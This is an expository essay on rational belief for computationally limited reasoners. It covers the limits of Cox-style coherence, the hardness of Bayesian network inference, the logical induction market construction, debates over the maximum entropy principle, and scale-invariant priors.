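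When people reasonably doubt a sum, they usually doubt that the person adding got it right. "The clerk added these figures correctly" is an ordinary empirical statement, and Cox treats it as one in his example of the bank statement. Probability theory can represent this doubt, but it doesn't allow someone who is certain of the axioms to doubt the sum itself.

An agent that charges 50 cents for a ticket paying $1 if the total is 885 will lose money to anyone who can add. That loss alone does not make the agent incoherent, because someone who has peeked into three boxes can also win money from a coherent person who has not. But the person who has not peeked can describe a situation, consistent with everything they know, in which they would have won. The agent selling tickets on the sum loses in every situation that its axioms allow.

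Jaynes asked for equal plausibilities in equivalent states of *knowledge*, so an agent that has not noticed that 298 + 587 is 885 might break no rule by treating the two differently. Restricting the rule to the very short equivalences that Cox's proof uses, such as the one between "A and B" and "B and A", would still demand too much of a limited reasoner. If any two propositions that differ by one easy step have equal plausibility, so do the two ends of a chain of a million easy steps, whether or not anyone has followed the chain. A limited reasoner must therefore be free to break the rule somewhere, and a realistic theory has to track which steps the reasoner has taken.

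### The cost of inference in networks

Programs that reason by probability usually store their probabilities in a compact form. In a Bayesian network, arrows point from each variable to those that depend on it directly, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. A network with hundreds of variables may need only a few thousand numbers, but computing an answer from them can still take too long.

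Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. These networks can encode logical formulas. Each atomic proposition becomes an independent fair coin toss, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a variable that its inputs fully determine. If a formula has n atomic propositions, and k of the 2ⁿ combinations of truth values make it true, then the variable representing the whole formula is true with probability k/2ⁿ. A fast way to compute this probability would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether the formula is a contradiction (k = 0) or a tautology (k = 2ⁿ).

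In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximation is also NP-hard in general, even if the answer may be off by any fixed amount below 1/2. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 1/2, but doing better is hard, as an example shows. Suppose an agent learns that a formula with 30 atomic propositions is true or that an unrelated event Q, with prior probability 2⁻⁴⁰, happened. If the formula is a contradiction, Q is now certain. If even one combination of truth values makes the formula true, the probability of Q is below 0.001. An estimate that is off by as much as 0.4 would still distinguish a contradiction from a formula that can be true.

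Constructions like this rely on extremely small probabilities. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that a randomised method quickly gives good approximations in networks without extreme probabilities, as long as there are only a few pieces of evidence. Peharz's circuits restrict the structure of the model instead. An engineer can therefore often achieve approximate coherence with a reasonable amount of computation, but only by choosing which questions the agent will be able to ask.

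### Earlier theories of limited reasoners

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. He later wrote about "dynamic" probabilities, which change as a person thinks, without any new observation. For example, a chess player sees the whole board but revises the chance of winning while calculating. Savage complained in 1967 that his own theory, taken literally, required anyone betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit first, even if that cost more than the prize.

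The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a remedy that same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He required a person to find B at least as probable as A only if they know that A implies B. This removes the demand for omniscience, but as Garrabrant and colleagues object, it gives no guidance on what to believe before finding a proof, when a limited reasoner needs it most. Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004, in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, and required coherence only within the limited set of sentences and inferences that a reasoner is using.

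For some questions, a limited reasoner can do very well with ordinary statistics. Cryptographic software needs large prime numbers, and about one in 690 numbers of 300 digits is prime. The software can run a randomised test that every prime passes and that any other number passes at most a quarter of the time. If a number passes 20 independent rounds, the probability that it is not prime falls below one in a billion. A fully coherent reasoner would have to assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1, since the axioms of arithmetic determine whether the number is prime, but in practice the software uses the number without a proof. This works because the test has a known error rate, and most open questions in mathematics have no such test.

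### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

More computing power would not solve the general problem. Suppose a program could estimate the probability of any arithmetical sentence to within 1/4, and that the probabilities met Gaifman's three conditions. A programmer could then write a second program, M, which refers to its own text. M runs the first program to estimate the probability of the sentence "M outputs 0". It then outputs 1 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

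M always stops, so arithmetic can prove what M outputs by following the computation. If M outputs 1, arithmetic refutes the sentence "M outputs 0", so the sentence has probability 0. The estimate was then at most 1/4, so M would have output 0. If M outputs 0, the sentence is a theorem and has probability 1. The estimate was then at least 3/4, so M would have output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no such estimating program exists if arithmetic is consistent.

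A reasoner that can run on a computer must therefore be incoherent about arithmetic at every moment, but it can become less incoherent over time. The theory of logical induction describes how.

### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined a market with a share for every sentence of a formal language. Each share pays $1 if its sentence is true. Every day, the reasoner posts a price for each share and has to buy or sell at that price, so a price of 30 cents expresses a belief of 0.3. Meanwhile, a slow process adds proved sentences to a list. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

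A trader is a program that takes the day number n and outputs a trading strategy, which sets how many shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices so far. The trader is efficient if its running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n. One simple trader compares the prices of A and "not not A". If A is 5 cents cheaper, it buys 0.05 shares of A and sells 0.05 shares of "not not A". It profits from the inconsistency whether or not A is true.

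A trader's holdings have a value in each world that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the sentences proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 100, the trader would have risked at most $50 and would then gain 50 cents a day without further risk. Traders can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5, and once "A or B" is proved, they are worth at least $10 in every world consistent with what has been proved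 so far.

De Finetti's betting argument in effect requires a reasoner to be safe against a bookmaker who knows all of logic. Under logical induction, the reasoner only has to limit how much it can lose to bookmakers who can compute their bets in polynomial time.

### How to find the prices

It is not obvious that such prices exist, because traders react to the prices and the prices have to allow for the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this with an algorithm that does the following each day:

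1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all the efficient ones, and scales down their orders so that none can lose more than a fixed budget in any world still open. Each trader appears with every budget, $1, $2 and so on.
2. It adds these orders together into one combined trader, giving weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ to trader k with a budget of b dollars.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

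The daily gains add up to less than $1, so the combined trader never exploits the market. No individual trader can exploit it either. If one could make unlimited gains, a fixed fraction of those gains would also be unlimited, and because the others together could not lose more than $2, the combined trader's gains would be unlimited too.

The prices in the third step exist because the orders are continuous. A continuous rule can raise the price of any share the combined trader wants to buy and lower the price of any share it wants to sell, within the limits of $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot gain. The algorithm tries one candidate after another until it finds a close enough approximation.

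Without continuity, a sentence about its own price could prevent the market from settling on a price. One such sentence is "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, no price would balance their orders. Continuous traders have to switch from buying to selling gradually, so there is a price at which they do neither. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices converge to 50 cents. Self-reference therefore causes little trouble here, unlike for the coherent program above.

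### What a logical inductor achieves

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a short argument for why such a simple criterion has strong consequences. If an efficient method could find a pattern in logic that the prices did not reflect, a trader could use that method to make money. So the prices must eventually reflect every such pattern.

The same kind of argument shows that each sentence's price converges. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices meet all of Gaifman's conditions, so they form a probability distribution over the worlds that the axioms allow.

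A reasoner could get the theorems right in the limit just by waiting for proofs, so the more impressive results concern what happens before the proofs arrive. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no general proof of this exists. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but checking it may take far longer than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches $1. Otherwise, a trader could keep profiting by buying these sentences for less than $1 and holding them until they were verified. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

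Logical inductors also learn relations between sentences. If a program must output 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs come to add up to $1, even while nobody can tell which is right. Where no efficient method can predict the answers, the prices settle at the observed frequency, so the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for digits of π too far along to compute in time.

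The results on calibration are weaker. Among sentences given a probability near 80%, the share that turns out true approaches 80% if it converges, but it may not converge. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block share a truth value that nobody can predict. A probability of 50% is right for each sentence, but each block, once complete, makes up about 90% of all the sentences so far. If true and false blocks happened to alternate, the share of true sentences would swing between about 9% and 91%, and the reasoner would look badly calibrated most of the time.

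### What the theory leaves out

These guarantees all concern the long run. A logical inductor remains one even if all its prices on day 23 are set to zero, because the criterion allows inaccurate prices on any finite number of days. It therefore guarantees nothing about the price of "298 + 587 = 885" on any particular day, although prices for a long series of such sums must eventually become accurate.

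Also, no program can compute, for every theorem and every threshold below $1 (such as 99 cents), a day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. Such a program would make it possible to decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do. For any sentence, one search would look for a proof, while another would look for a threshold that the price failed to exceed after the computed day. The price of a sentence without a proof eventually stays below some threshold under $1, so one of the two searches would always succeed.

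The algorithm is also extremely slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it is a theoretical model with no practical use as it stands. They suggest that someone might try a small set of fast traders in a narrow domain, with approximate methods for finding the prices.

Generalisations remain a weak point, as Chapman might have expected. A logical inductor for arithmetic comes to assign high probability to the claim that no proof below a given length leads to a contradiction, even for lengths that grow extremely fast. But its price for "no proof of any length leads to a contradiction" converges to something strictly between $0 and $1, because the axioms, if consistent, neither prove nor refute the sentence. This violates Gaifman's extra rule for generalisations. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process can converge to beliefs that obey this rule, are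 coherent even in a weak sense, and keep the probabilities of unproved sentences away from 0 and 1.

### Cox's requirements over time

A logical inductor meets some of Van Horn's requirements every day and others only in the limit:

| Requirement | On a given day | In the limit |
|---|---|---|
| R1: a single number | Holds | Holds |
| R2: agreement with logic | Can fail | Holds |
| R3: a function for "not" | Can fail | Holds, as 1 − x |
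| R5: a function for "and" | Can fail | Holds, as multiplication |

The underlying problem is that R2 fails, and the others fail with it. Two sentences may both cost 40 cents while their negations cost 50 and 70 cents, so no function can give the price of a negation from the price of the original sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of A given B as the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at 100%. Without the cap, the product rule would be true by definition, but on day 17 "A and B" might cost 12 cents and B 1 cent, for a conditional probability of 1,200%. The cap reduces this to 100%, and the product rule then fails. The density requirement, R4, matters less here, because the limiting prices form a probability distribution whether or not their values leave gaps.

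The designer of an agent that reasons in this way has to plan for incoherent beliefs, because the agent must act at a finite time and its beliefs become coherent only in the limit. When beliefs are incoherent, textbook formulas can give absurd results. Suppose a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and the agent has not yet noticed that it can lie in only one of ten equal intervals. If the agent gives each interval probability 0.9, and we calculate the expected value by multiplying the lower end of each interval by its probability and adding the results, we get 4.05. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by averaging the probabilities that the quantity exceeds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, which cannot give more than 1.

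Their market also suggests that a designer could build such an agent by adding many small checkers, each of which tests for one kind of inconsistency and adjusts the beliefs to reduce it. A checker that compares the agent's beliefs in A and "not A" is useful even if it has no information about A. The agent's beliefs would still contain errors, but fewer of the kind that a quick, repeatable check can find.

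A logical inductor spreads its effort over all sentences, but an agent about to act needs to consider the few that bear on its choice. It also needs to know when further thought is no longer worthwhile, as Savage pointed out. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, deals more directly with action. Its agent faces a series of decisions and tests efficient hypotheses that each predict the reward for a particular choice. The agent keeps following the hypotheses whose predicted rewards it actually receives. The guarantees also concern the long run, so they offer little protection to an agent whose first serious mistake would be fatal.

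## Maximum entropy as a rule for choosing probabilities

A reasoner can obey every rule that Cox derived and still start from almost any probabilities. Costa (2025) illustrates this in *From Hume to Jaynes* with Laplace's question about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose two robots have each seen 10,000 sunrises without a miss. One began by treating every long-run frequency of sunrises between 0 and 1 as equally probable. The other gave probability 1/2 to a frequency of exactly 1 and spread the remaining half evenly. Both have applied probability theory correctly, and both are now almost certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, but the first gives "the sun will always rise" probability 0 and the second gives it 0.9999.

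Jaynes wanted equal states of knowledge to yield equal plausibilities. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he complained that the "personalistic" Bayesians offered many different priors for one state of knowledge, and that such opinions belonged to psychology. Symmetry gives a unique answer when a robot knows only that a die has six faces, but not when it also has information that breaks the symmetry, such as that the die's average is 4.5 instead of 3.5. For such cases, Jaynes had already proposed a rule in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), which is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that fit what is known.

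### Entropy and the exponential form

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as a measure of how uncertain a probability distribution leaves someone about the outcome. For n outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

- H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

An outcome with probability 0 contributes nothing to the entropy H. H is 0 when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n outcomes are equally probable. For a fair die the maximum is log 6, or about 1.79 with natural logarithms. Because −log pᵢ is larger for less probable outcomes, it can be read as a measure of surprise, and entropy is then the reasoner's expected surprise.

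Relative entropy measures how far a distribution p lies from a reference distribution q:

- D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The relative entropy D(p‖q) is 0 if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. If q is uniform over n outcomes, D(p‖q) equals log n − H(p), so minimising relative entropy is the same as maximising entropy. Minimising relative entropy also covers a robot that starts with a non-uniform distribution and changes it as little as possible when it learns something new.

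In most applications the new information is an expected value. The robot knows that some quantity, which has the value fᵢ in outcome i, averages F. Lagrange's method finds the distribution in four steps:

1. Attach each constraint to the entropy with an unknown multiplier: −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + a(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ pᵢfᵢ − F).
2. Differentiate with respect to pᵢ and set the result to zero: −log pᵢ − 1 + a + λfᵢ = 0.
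3. Solve for pᵢ. Since the probabilities add up to 1, pᵢ = exp(λfᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(λfⱼ) over all outcomes.
4. Choose λ so that the average comes out as F.

Entropy is strictly concave (it curves downwards in every direction), so this solution is the only maximum. Each additional constraint on an expected value adds another term of the same kind to the exponent.

Jaynes's standard example is a die whose mean roll is 4.5. *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) treats it as a simple model of how physicists use the rule. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability proportional to exp(λfᵢ), where fᵢ is the number on the face and λ is 0.371, so each face is 1.449 times as probable as the one before. The table also gives two alternative distributions with mean 4.5.

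| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 |
| Average over all loadings | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 0.153 | 0.261 | 0.342 |

Nothing in Cox's theorem favours one row over another, so the case for maximum entropy has to come from elsewhere.

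### The argument from counting

In 1968, Jaynes defended the rule by counting sequences. Suppose someone rolls the die 1,000 times and the average is 4.5. Among the sequences with that average, those with the maximum-entropy proportions (54 ones, 79 twos, 114 threes, 166 fours, 240 fives and 347 sixes) outnumber those with the proportions in the sum-of-squares row by about 50 million to one. In general, the number of sequences with given proportions grows roughly as exp(N × H), where N is the number of rolls and H is the entropy of the proportions. The two entropies, 1.614 and 1.596, differ only slightly, but the difference is multiplied by N in the exponent. With 50 rolls, the ratio is only about 2.

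Jaynes claimed that if the robot has included every constraint that operates in the experiment, the maximum-entropy proportions are by far the most likely. A real die need not behave this way, but if the prediction fails, some constraint is missing. He thought the rule was most useful when its predictions failed, and his example was the physics of about 1900. Willard Gibbs's theory, which amounts to maximising entropy for a given average energy, predicted the wrong heat capacities. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, a discovery that began quantum theory.

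Jaynes later tried the rule on 20,000 throws of a real die, recorded in the nineteenth century by the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf. The average was 3.598. Given only that average, maximum entropy assigns a probability of 0.164 to a three and 0.169 to a four, but the observed frequencies were 0.145 and 0.142, far outside chance variation. Jaynes inferred that the die was slightly too long between those two faces. The example also shows that the mean may reveal little about how a die is loaded.

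The counting argument also assumes that every sequence of rolls has equal weight, as if the robot had been sure that the die was fair and the rolls independent. A fair die has less than one chance in 10⁷⁷ of averaging 4.5 or more over 1,000 rolls, so anyone who saw that average would conclude that the die was loaded. The third row of the table shows the answer of a robot that allowed for a loaded die. It began by treating every possible set of six long-run frequencies as equally probable, and then learned that the long-run average was 4.5. Its answer is the centre of the set of distributions that fit, which *Invariant Equivocation*, by Jürgen Landes and George Masterton, calls the "centre of mass" and connects with maximum entropy. *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus* (Porta Mana, 2017) also compares the rule with Bayesian models of this kind, in which the order of the rolls carries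 no information. The counting argument supports maximum entropy only for a robot whose prior already weights sequences equally, so it doesn't solve the original problem of choosing a prior.

### Consistency axioms

John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried in 1980 to derive the rule without counting anything. They considered procedures that take a starting distribution and some constraints and choose a new distribution by minimising some function. They then required four things:

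- Uniqueness: the procedure gives a single answer.
- Invariance: the answer does not depend on the choice of coordinates.
- System independence: separate information about separate systems leads to the same answer whether the robot handles the systems apart or together.
- Subset independence: information about how probability divides within one group of outcomes does not alter how it divides within another group.

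They concluded that every such procedure gives the same answers as minimising relative entropy. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, examined proofs of this kind and found that a family of rules satisfies the requirements if they are read more weakly. Each rule maximises a Rényi entropy, log(Σ pᵢʳ)/(1 − r), for some positive r other than 1. As r approaches 1, the Rényi entropy approaches Shannon's entropy. With r = 2, the rule minimises the sum of the squared probabilities, which gives the second row of the table.

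The disagreement is about what system independence requires. Suppose the robot knows that each of two dice has mean 4.5 and knows nothing about any connection between them. Maximum entropy makes the dice independent. The sum-of-squares rule, applied to the 36 pairs of faces, gives probability 0 to every total of 4 or less. It also gives a one on either die probability 0.040, up from 0.024 when the rule is applied to that die alone, although each constraint concerns only one die. Shore and Johnson require joint and separate treatment to agree even in this case, which disqualifies the rule. On the weaker reading, the two treatments have to agree only if the robot already knows that the dice are independent, and all the Rényi rules pass.

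The results for r = 2 are hard to defend as a description of two unrelated dice, but excluding them requires the premise that a robot with no information about a connection should assume there is none. *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (Caticha, 2021) makes this premise explicit by listing the privileged role of independence in science among the criteria its method must meet. *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* (Toda, 2011) also has to modify Jaynes's axioms before deriving the rule.

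Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská gave another derivation in 1990, for beliefs about a finite set of propositions. Theirs is more general in one respect, because they did not assume that the procedure maximises or minimises anything. They required, among other things, that renaming the possibilities change nothing, that irrelevant information have no effect, and that small changes in the constraints not cause jumps in the probabilities. But they too needed a premise about independence: if the robot knows only the probability of A given C and that of B given C, it must treat A and B as independent given C. *Maximum Entropy and Inductive Logic II* (Landes 2015) treats derivation from desiderata like these as the classical one.

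This premise is a problem for a robot that has to learn. Jaynes showed that if the robot knows only the expected number of successes in a series of trials, and maximises entropy over whole sequences, the resulting distribution makes the trials independent. He presented this as a success because it reproduces the standard theory of repeated trials. But a robot that treats rolls of a die as independent learns nothing about later rolls from earlier ones. If it applies the rule to whole sequences of rolls with mean 4.5, it gives a six on the next roll a probability of 0.347, even after a hundred sixes in a row. The Bayesian with the unknown bag of balls could learn from the first draw only because its prior did not treat the draws as independent.

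### Caution about the worst case

The Danish mathematician Flemming Topsøe found a different kind of justification in 1979, which Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid extended in 2004. Suppose the robot knows only that the true distribution has mean 4.5. It must announce a distribution q before a roll, and it receives a penalty of −log qᵢ if face i comes up. The penalty is small if the robot thought the outcome probable, and grows without limit as the probability it assigned to the outcome approaches zero.

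If the robot announces the maximum-entropy distribution, its loss on face i is log Z − λi. This is linear in i, so the expected loss depends only on the mean and equals log Z − 4.5λ = 1.614 for every true distribution that fits the constraint. If the robot announces any other distribution q, the true distribution could be the maximum-entropy one, and the expected loss would then exceed 1.614 by the relative entropy between the two. The maximum-entropy distribution therefore has the smallest worst-case expected loss.

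This proof assumes nothing about independence and does not need a long series of rolls, but it does depend on the loss function. Suppose the robot's loss is instead the squared distance between its announced probabilities and the result, counting 1 for the face that came up and 0 for the others. The same reasoning then leads to the sum-of-squares row, whose expected loss is 0.776 whatever the true distribution. Grünwald and Dawid showed that many other loss functions likewise have their own entropies. Logarithmic loss is a natural choice for a program that compresses data or whose bets compound over time, and less natural for one that has to decide which part to replace in a broken machine.

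Landes and Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, prove a similar result for a broader class of losses, which leads to a broader class of entropies. They suggest that a further requirement, language invariance, favours standard entropy. Language invariance means roughly that enlarging the robot's vocabulary should not change its beliefs about what it could already express. Even so, the argument rests only on caution. A robot that suspects a lead weight behind the one may reasonably accept a worse worst case for a better expected result.

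### Friedman and Shimony's objection

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony asked what the robot believed about the mean before it was told. If "the mean is m" is a proposition the robot can learn like any other, the robot must already have a probability for each value of m. Its present probability for any face must then be the average of the probabilities it would have after learning each value.

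For a die with the exponential form, "one or six" is more probable than "three or four" for every mean except 3.5, because exp(λ) + exp(6λ) is greater than exp(3λ) + exp(4λ) unless λ = 0. If the mean is 4.5, for example, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.28. Before learning the mean, however, the robot gives both propositions probability 1/3, so the difference between them must average zero over the possible means. Since the difference is never negative, this can happen only if the robot was already certain that the mean was 3.5. It therefore gave "the mean is 4.5" probability 0 until the moment it learned it.

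Jaynes avoids this problem by separating constraints from data. In *Prior Probabilities* he defined information as "testable" if one can check whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. A mean is testable because it restricts which distributions the robot may hold, and it is not an event with its own probability. His example is an impurity atom that can occupy any of n sites in a crystal. X-ray experiments have shown that a certain function of its position averages 0.3. Maximizing entropy subject to this average gives a prior over the sites. The experimenter then fires neutrons at the crystal and uses Bayes' theorem to update the prior with the number reflected. In *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Foley and Scharfenaker (2024) likewise use observations in the likelihood (the probability of the data on each hypothesis) and expected values as constraints on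 the prior.

The distinction removes the contradiction, but Jaynes's own example blurs it. The figure of 0.3 was an average over "many previous instances", and the results of those instances are data. A reader makes this point in a comment on the LessWrong post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*. Someone who knows only the average can still start with a distribution over whole sequences of results, discard the sequences with a different average, and work out the probability of the next result. This is ordinary conditionalisation, without optimisation, and its answer depends on the starting distribution.

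A user needs a rule for turning an observed average into a constraint, which Uffink (1996) calls a constraint rule in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*. The usual rule sets the expected value equal to the observed average, but there are others, and Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for the usual one unsatisfactory. The choice matters, for example, when the sample is small. If a die shows six on its first two rolls, the average is 6, and the only distribution with mean 6 gives the other five faces probability 0, so a robot that followed the usual rule would be certain of a six on the next roll.

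### Judy Benjamin and the conflict with conditionalisation

In a 1981 example by Bas van Fraassen, a soldier named Judy Benjamin is lost on an exercise. The area is half Red territory and half Blue, and each half is divided equally into a headquarters area and a second-company area. She assigns probability 0.5 to being in Blue territory and 0.25 to being in each of the two Red areas. Her headquarters then radios that if she is in Red territory, the chance that she is in the Red headquarters area is 3/4.

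The report concerns only what holds if she is in Red, so most people expect the probability of Blue to stay at 0.5. But the distribution that fits the report and is closest to her old one in relative entropy gives Blue about 0.533. The change within Red adds 0.131 times the probability of Red to the relative entropy, so moving a little probability from Red to Blue lowers the total. Any other uneven split within Red would also have raised the probability of Blue. If she had known such a report was coming, she could therefore have predicted, before hearing it, that the probability of Blue would rise or stay the same. Friedman and Shimony found the same pattern with the die.

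Defenders can point out that if Judy had been told she was certainly not in the Red second-company area, ordinary conditionalisation would have raised the probability of Blue to 2/3. This makes it less strange that a report of 3/4 raises it slightly. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, by Stefan Lukits, argues that an intuitive analysis of the case supports the entropy rule and that its opponents misapply independence assumptions. Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, explains the shift as charity towards the informant, whom Judy trusts to have left out nothing relevant.

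A Bayesian would ask how likely headquarters was to send this message if she were in each area. The entropy rule's answer is right if the message was about 14% more likely in Blue than in Red. If it was equally likely in both, the probability of Blue should stay at 0.5. The story gives no reason to expect a 14% difference, so a charitable reading alone does not seem enough to justify the rule's answer. An agent that knows how its informant decides what to report should use that knowledge and condition on having received the message.

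In a 1986 paper, Teddy Seidenfeld showed that maximum entropy agrees with conditionalisation when the robot starts from a uniform distribution and the constraints only make events certain or impossible, but not for constraints in general. Giffin's *Maximum Entropy* (2008) argues that the two methods are fully compatible and derives Bayes' rule from relative entropy. The robot has a joint distribution over hypotheses and possible data, and then observes the data x. The relative entropy splits into a part for the data and a part for the hypotheses given the data. The observation fixes the first part, and the second is smallest when each hypothesis keeps its old probability given x. The derivation is sound, but it does not settle how to handle a constraint on a mean, because an observation makes an event certain and Seidenfeld had already found agreement for constraints of that kind.

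Giffin also discusses constraints whose results depend on the order in which they are applied. Suppose the robot adopts the mean of 4.5 and then learns that a particular roll was even. Conditionalisation gives a probability of 0.59 for a six. If the robot first learns that the roll was even and then imposes a mean of 4.5 on the three remaining faces, the probability is only 0.47. The first answer is right if 4.5 is the average of all rolls, and the second if it is the average of the even ones. A program that stores "mean = 4.5" without recording which rolls were averaged cannot determine which answer is right.

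### Williamson's objective Bayesianism

In *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, Jon Williamson (2023) defends the rule without relying on Jaynes's account of what probabilities are. He argues that degrees of belief should be probabilities, should fit the evidence, and should otherwise be as even as possible. If there are four possible outcomes and the evidence gives one of them a chance of 0.1, each of the others should get 0.3. He justifies all three norms on the grounds that beliefs guide action and should not expose a person to avoidable losses. For the last norm, he uses a default loss function, representing the losses one might expect before knowing what decisions lie ahead. This improves on simply appealing to caution, though an agent built for one job usually knows a good deal about its losses in advance.

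In Williamson's approach, an agent that gets new evidence recalculates the most even distribution from all its evidence, and conditional probabilities play a smaller part than they do for other Bayesians. Williamson can therefore deny Friedman and Shimony's premise that present beliefs must be averages of future ones. Many Bayesians would find that premise harder to give up than maximum entropy, and *Invariant Equivocation* concedes that objective Bayesianism is still a minority view.

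The most even distribution depends on which possibilities the agent distinguishes, as in the case of life around Sirius. Williamson takes the possibilities from the agent's own language, because he thinks languages evolve to describe the world efficiently and so contain implicit evidence about it. That may be true of English, but the argument is less convincing for a machine that uses a list of states a programmer wrote last week, because the list has not evolved in this way.

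His logic extends the rule to sentences with quantifiers. If the only evidence gives "everything is U" probability 0.7, then "the first thing is U" gets 0.85, because the remaining 0.3 is split evenly between cases where the first thing is U and cases where it isn't. With no evidence at all, the rule weights all cases equally, so it has the same difficulty with learning as Van Horn's 2017 theorem. The agent can learn only through the norm about evidence, which requires the agent to match its beliefs to the chances its observations support.

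### Where an agent's constraints come from

A designer who wants to use maximum entropy should first ask where the expected values will come from. In physics, they often describe a system with so many possible microscopic states that the predictions are extremely sharp. Jaynes gives a typical relative width of 10⁻¹², so doubts about the rule hardly matter in practice. An agent judging one broken machine or one supplier can't rely on such sharp predictions, and the die table shows how much reasonable rules can differ.

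An agent sometimes receives an average without the data behind it. A manufacturer's data sheet may give a mean lifetime, a public body may publish only totals, or an engineer may specify the average load a system has to carry. Maximum entropy is then a reasonable default, because it yields a definite distribution and gives positive probability to every outcome the constraints leave open. Foley and Scharfenaker also allow approximate constraints, which only have to hold within some tolerance. These are safer for an agent that reads other people's documents, because the figures in them may be wrong.

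If the average comes from the agent's own observations, the agent should keep those observations and condition on them. This prevents it from becoming certain of a six after two rolls and retains information that the average discards, such as the shortage of threes and fours in Wolf's throws. The agent also needs a prior under which one observation can change the probability of the next, so the designer should not apply the rule to whole sequences if the agent is meant to learn from them. An agent that acts on a maximum-entropy distribution can keep comparing its predictions with what happens and treat a persistent mismatch as evidence of a missing constraint, as Jaynes did with the die. For continuous quantities the rule is incomplete because its answer depends on the choice of parameter, and Jaynes accepted that it needed a further principle.

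## Objective and universal priors

For continuous quantities, Jaynes turned to his demand that a robot in equal states of knowledge assign equal probabilities. An example from Bas van Fraassen shows how hard this is to apply. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre, and the robot knows nothing else about them. If it spreads probability evenly over side length, the next cube has a side under half a metre with probability 1/2. Cubes that small have a face area under 1/4 square metre and a volume under 1/8 cubic metre, so spreading probability evenly over area gives them a probability of 1/4, and spreading it evenly over volume gives 1/8.

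In the Sirius example, one list of possibilities contained a fact that the other lacked. Here length, area and volume carry exactly the same information, so that reply isn't available. Maximum entropy doesn't help either. For a continuous quantity x, Jaynes defined entropy relative to a reference density m(x):

- H = −∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx

Without any constraints, the distribution that maximises H is m itself. The robot therefore needs a prior for complete ignorance before it can use the rule.

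### Indifference between problems

Jaynes proposed applying indifference to problems rather than events. If a change of description turns one problem into another that the robot has no reason to treat differently, the prior must have the same form in both. He imagined two observers who estimate the rate of random events by counting them. Their watches run at different speeds, so one observer's rate λ′ is q times the other's rate λ.

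1. Both observers describe the same process, so their densities f and g must give corresponding ranges the same probability: f(λ) = q × g(qλ).
2. Neither knows anything about the time scale, so they are in the same state of knowledge, and f = g.
3. Therefore f(λ) = q × f(qλ) for every q, which is possible only if f(λ) is proportional to 1/λ.

The same prior, with density proportional to 1/λ, holds for any scale parameter λ (a quantity that sets the size of the data), while ignorance of a location gives a uniform density. The 1/λ prior spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of λ, so the range from 1 to 10 is as probable as the range from 10 to 100. It also gives the same probabilities whether the factory's cubes are described by length, area or volume. If their sides are between 1 centimetre and 1 metre, a side under half a metre has probability 0.85 on all three descriptions.

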